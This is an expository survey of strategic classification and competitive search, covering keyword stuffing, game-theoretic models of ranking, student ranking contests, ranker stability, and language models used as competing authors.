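Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat classification as a game with two moves. First the designer publishes a classifier. Then each author, who knows the rule, decides whether to change a text x into some other text y at a cost of c(x, y). Being accepted is worth 1 to the author and being rejected −1, so an author whose text would be rejected makes the cheapest change that gets it accepted, provided that:

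c(x, y) < 2

The designer wants to classify as many texts as possible correctly, based on what they were before anyone changed them. The spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues also anticipated the spammer's best move, but their spammer didn't suspect that the filter had changed. Here the designer needs a rule that works even though everyone knows what the rule is.

Suppose a search engine lists pages about diving cameras as expert advice if they contain enough of ten technical terms, such as "housing" and "depth rating". Experts' pages naturally contain at least six of the terms, and other pages contain five or fewer. A listing is worth $200 to an author and adding each term costs $80, so authors will add at most two terms.

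| Terms in the original page | Written by an expert | Threshold of 6: author spends | Threshold of 6: listed | Threshold of 8: author spends | Threshold of 8: listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | $0 | No | $0 | No |
| 4 | No | $160 | Yes | $0 | No |
| 5 | No | $80 | Yes | $0 | No |
| 6 | Yes | $0 | Yes | $160 | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | $0 | Yes | $80 | Yes |
| 8 or more | Yes | $0 | Yes | $0 | Yes |

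With a threshold of 8, the engine makes no mistakes, and authors who aren't experts stop stuffing their pages because it is no longer worth the effort. But experts whose pages had six or seven terms now have to add terms their pages didn't need to reach the threshold.

A higher threshold also burdens some authors more than others. If adding a term costs the owner of a small site $120, that owner can afford only one, so an expert page with six terms on that site is listed under the lower threshold but not under the higher one. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows more generally that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between the burdens on advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

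The camera example has what Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

The cost of changing a text depends on one number for the new text and one for the old, here $80 times the number of terms in each. When costs have this form, a nearly optimal classifier can be learned efficiently from labelled examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best classifier is then always a threshold, and calls this assumption about costs strong and somewhat unrealistic. For costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is also hard to find a locally optimal classifier, one that no small change would improve.

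Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of changing a review on the revenue the spammer would lose, for example by removing a link to malware. The method was more accurate than a standard support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

### Twenty pages that stuff keywords

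A ranking has no fixed threshold, because rivals can keep raising the score to beat.

Ben Basat and Kravi (2016), in *The Ranking Game*, simulated authors competing for rank by keyword stuffing. For each of 79 search queries, they took the top 20 news articles under BM25 and treated each as a player. A player in position i received 1/i, minus 0.05 for each added word. Players took turns, lowest-ranked first, and could add up to three query words per turn. The game ended when no player could gain by adding more, or after ten rounds.

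These payoffs concentrate the competition near the top. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to the payoff, which is profitable even if it takes nine words. Moving from tenth to ninth adds only 0.011, which is unprofitable even if it takes one word.

By the end, precision at 3 (the share of relevant pages in the top three) had fallen from 0.51 to 0.46, and precision at 10 had fallen from 0.47 to 0.43. Neither drop was statistically significant. Ben Basat and Kravi assumed that stuffing never changes whether a page is relevant, so the figures don't measure any harm to the text.

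The researchers then tried to make stuffing less rewarding by adding some randomness to the ranking. For each position, the ranker picks at random among the remaining pages that score at least a fraction ρ of the best remaining score. A page that barely outscores a rival can therefore still rank below it.

This reduced stuffing when ρ was below 0.95 but increased it when ρ was higher. Suppose two pages score 1.00 and 0.97. Under ordinary BM25, the leading page's author has no reason to add anything. With ρ at 0.96, the scores are close enough that a coin flip decides the order, but the author can avoid the coin flip by raising the page's score to just above 1.01, which may take only one more keyword. With ρ at 0.80, the score would have to exceed 1.21, and the safer position may not be worth the extra words.

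Less stuffing didn't mean better results. With ρ at 0.9, precision was about the same as after the ordinary competition.

### When ranking by relevance narrows what authors write

Most search systems order documents by their probability of being relevant to the query, a rule called the probability ranking principle, which dates from 1977. This order serves users at least as well as any other if the collection is fixed, all users want the same thing, and each document's relevance is independent of the others.

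Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, showed that this can fail once authors choose what to write. The following example uses their model with simpler numbers. Out of every 100 searches, 70 are about choosing a diving camera and 30 are about repairing one. Two websites each publish one page, and searchers read only the top result. A page only about the searcher's topic is worth 1 point to the searcher, and a page that covers both topics is worth 0.9, because the searcher has to skip half of it. The website earns the same number of points as the searcher.

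Ranking by relevance always puts a dedicated page above a mixed one. The alternative ranker does the same, except in searches about choosing a camera, where it puts the mixed page above the dedicated one 30% of the time.

| What the two websites publish | Points under relevance ranking | Points with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Both: choosing | 35 and 35 | 35 and 35 |
| One: choosing; the other: both topics | 70 and 27 | 49 and 45.9 |
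| One: choosing; the other: repairs | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Both: both topics | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 |

Under relevance ranking, both websites write about choosing a camera, and each earns 35 points. A site that switched to repairs would earn 30, and one that switched to a mixed page would earn 27. Because neither site writes about repairs, searchers get 70 points out of a possible 100.

With some randomness, a website that switches to a mixed page earns 45.9 points instead of 35. The other website then does best by staying with its dedicated page, which earns 49. Searchers now get 94.9 points in total. People choosing a camera lose a little, since 30% of them see the mixed page first, but people with a broken camera find something useful. (The websites could also settle into choosing their topics at random, in which case searchers would get about 90 points on average.)

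Randomness can also help when authors differ in skill. Suppose two topics are equally popular. Author A could write a page worth 1.00 on the first or 0.95 on the second. Author B could write one worth 0.90 on the first but knows nothing about the second. Under relevance ranking, A takes the first topic, B's page is never seen, and nobody covers the second. If the ranker picks at random, with equal odds, between pages of similar quality, A can expect only 0.50 from the first topic and moves to the second, so both topics have a good page.

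Ben Basat and colleagues proved that when two authors differ in skill, the best possible outcome can be worth up to twice as much to searchers as the stable outcome under relevance ranking. With a suitable randomized ranking rule, the best possible outcome is worth at most 1.683 times as much as the stable one.

Relevance ranking still has the best possible worst-case guarantee in some versions of the model. This holds when every page covers one topic and all authors write equally well, and also when a mixed page is worth no more than a third of a dedicated one.

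The model also assumes that an author's reward equals the reader's benefit, which rules out stuffed pages that rank well but help nobody. Relevance ranking can therefore reduce the range of topics even without spam.

Whether such a competition settles depends on what authors can change. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) models authors who choose from a fixed list of topics. If each author keeps making changes that improve their own position, they reach a stable state under relevance ranking but may not under other rankers.

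*The Search for Stability* (2023) models authors who each start with a document and can move it closer to what searchers want. Ranking by relevance serves readers best in the short term but can leave no stable state. Two authors might keep outranking each other with small changes until one decides the changes are no longer worthwhile and returns to the original page. The other can then undo some changes too, and the contest starts again. The paper proposes two other families of ranking functions that are more stable.

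### Contests between students

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues studied how people compete when they don't know the ranking function, as is usual on the web. They recruited 52 students from an information retrieval course and ran a contest for each of 31 search queries. Each contest had five students, except one that had six, and each student took part in three.

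The students started from an example of a relevant document and wrote plain texts of up to 150 words. After each of eight rounds, they saw the ranking and everyone's documents and could revise their own. High ranks earned bonus points towards their course grade. LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees, ranked the documents using features such as the share of the query's words that a document contained. The ranker penalised documents that human annotators had marked as keyword-stuffed and put copies of other documents last, though students could copy parts.

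All but two students won at least one round, and most never held first place for more than three rounds in a row.

Raifer and colleagues found that losers imitated winners. In documents that had lost at least four rounds before winning, the number of query words moved towards the winner's level, whether it had been higher or lower. Other features, such as the share of very common words, did the same.

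Raifer and colleagues explain why this makes sense for an author who knows little about the ranker. Suppose a page that uses the search word twice loses to one that uses it eight times. If scores rise up to some ideal number of uses and fall beyond it, the ideal must be more than two. The loser can't win by using the word less often, so it should move towards eight, while the winner has no reason to change. Their proof assumes that the ranker has a single ideal level for each feature. LambdaMART has no such level, but the students behaved much as if it did.

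Imitation also made the results predictable. In rounds with a new winner, a classifier predicted which document would win from how each had changed and how similar it was to the previous winner. It correctly labelled 87.8% of the documents as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for labelling every document a loser.

Documents that added words from the query were more likely to win, whether or not the previous winner had used those words. Winning documents also became more repetitive over time, possibly because they used the query's words more often. Documents with milder stuffing could therefore still win despite the penalty for stuffing.

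The share of relevant documents fell during the contest, although 87% of all documents were relevant. The students had little reason to care about relevance for its own sake, since their grades depended on rank.

### Rankers that change their order less often

When every author keeps editing, rankings can change quickly even if the documents hardly differ. In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) asked whether regularisation makes rankings steadier. Regularisation in a linear ranker penalises large weights. Lowd and Meek strengthened a similar penalty to make their spam filter harder to fool.

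If an edit changes a document's features by v, a linear ranker's score changes by at most:

‖w‖ · ‖v‖

‖w‖ is the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and ‖v‖ is the size of the edit, measured the same way. With weights of 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5, so an edit of size 0.2 can change the score by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1. Stronger regularisation lowers this limit by shrinking ‖w‖.

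However, a lower limit doesn't guarantee a steadier ranking, because halving every weight also halves the gaps between documents' scores and leaves their order unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence about stability than the formula is.

Goren and colleagues ranked the students' documents from each round with RankSVM, a linear ranker, and with LambdaMART, then measured how much each ranker's order changed from one round to the next. Stronger regularisation was associated with more stable rankings for both, and RankSVM's rankings were more stable than LambdaMART's.

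| | RankSVM | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which first place changed hands | 40% | 60% |
| Pairs of documents that swapped order | 26% | 34% |
| Ranking quality (NDCG@5) | 0.854 | 0.837 |

The difference in quality was not statistically significant. The comparison may also favour RankSVM, because the students were responding to rankings from a version of LambdaMART. If they had been responding to RankSVM's rankings, they might have found edits that changed its order more often. Too much regularisation can also reduce ranking quality, as it did for the most strongly regularised versions of RankSVM on ordinary web pages.

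Stable rankings aren't always better. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, a review of this research, points out that randomness makes rankings less stable but can let more authors reach the top and give them a reason to cover more topics.

### Language models as authors

Contests with students are slow and hard to scale, so researchers have begun to replace the students with language models. *CSP* (2025) introduced a simulator for such contests.

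In a study from the same year by Bardas and colleagues, language models given a few examples raised a document's rank in a single round about as well as human authors did. *RLRF* (2025) trained language models on feedback from the ranker, and they did better over repeated rounds than models given only examples. Both results are about outranking other authors, and a higher rank is not evidence that a document has become more useful to readers.

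Language models seem to imitate winners too. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports this behaviour and warns that it makes the documents in a collection more alike. The rewriting instructions that Bagga and colleagues optimised for product listings also ended up resembling one another, which fits this pattern. A search engine could respond by choosing varied results, and *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) examines whether competition then stabilises.

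Cheap rewriting may matter more than any difference in how language models compete. In the diving camera example, a threshold of 8 worked because each extra term cost $80. If a language model cuts the cost to $20, an author will add up to nine terms to get a listing worth $200. A page that started with one term can reach all ten, so no threshold separates experts from everyone else. The search engine would need evidence that is still expensive to fake, such as a record of actual camera tests.

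### When optimisation helps readers

Authors who compete for rank can also improve their pages. An author might test a camera at 30 metres and report the result, which would add the missing technical terms. The page would then deserve its higher position, but the change would still count as gaming under the strategic classification model, in which authors are judged by their original pages.

Whether readers gain depends on what the ranker rewards. Competition produces more tests if only a real test raises the score, but if a list of terms works just as well, authors will choose the list because it takes less work. Rankers can discourage some of this padding. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) notes that extra query words raise a document's score only up to a point, after which measures of document quality can lower it.

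Competition can also waste effort without changing the ranking. If two rivals in the keyword-stuffing simulation each add five words and keep their places, readers get longer pages in the same order, and each rival gives up 0.25, half the gain from moving from second place to first.

The hardest case is an edit that makes a page better for one search but the collection worse as a whole. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) argue that even legitimate optimisation can harm search in the long run by narrowing the range of topics covered. Suppose a page about diving cameras includes the only good instructions on the web for replacing a particular seal. If its author deletes them to rank higher in searches for cameras, people choosing a camera get a more focused page, and the page contains no spam for a filter to catch. But people with a leaking camera can no longer find the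 instructions, however good the ranker is.
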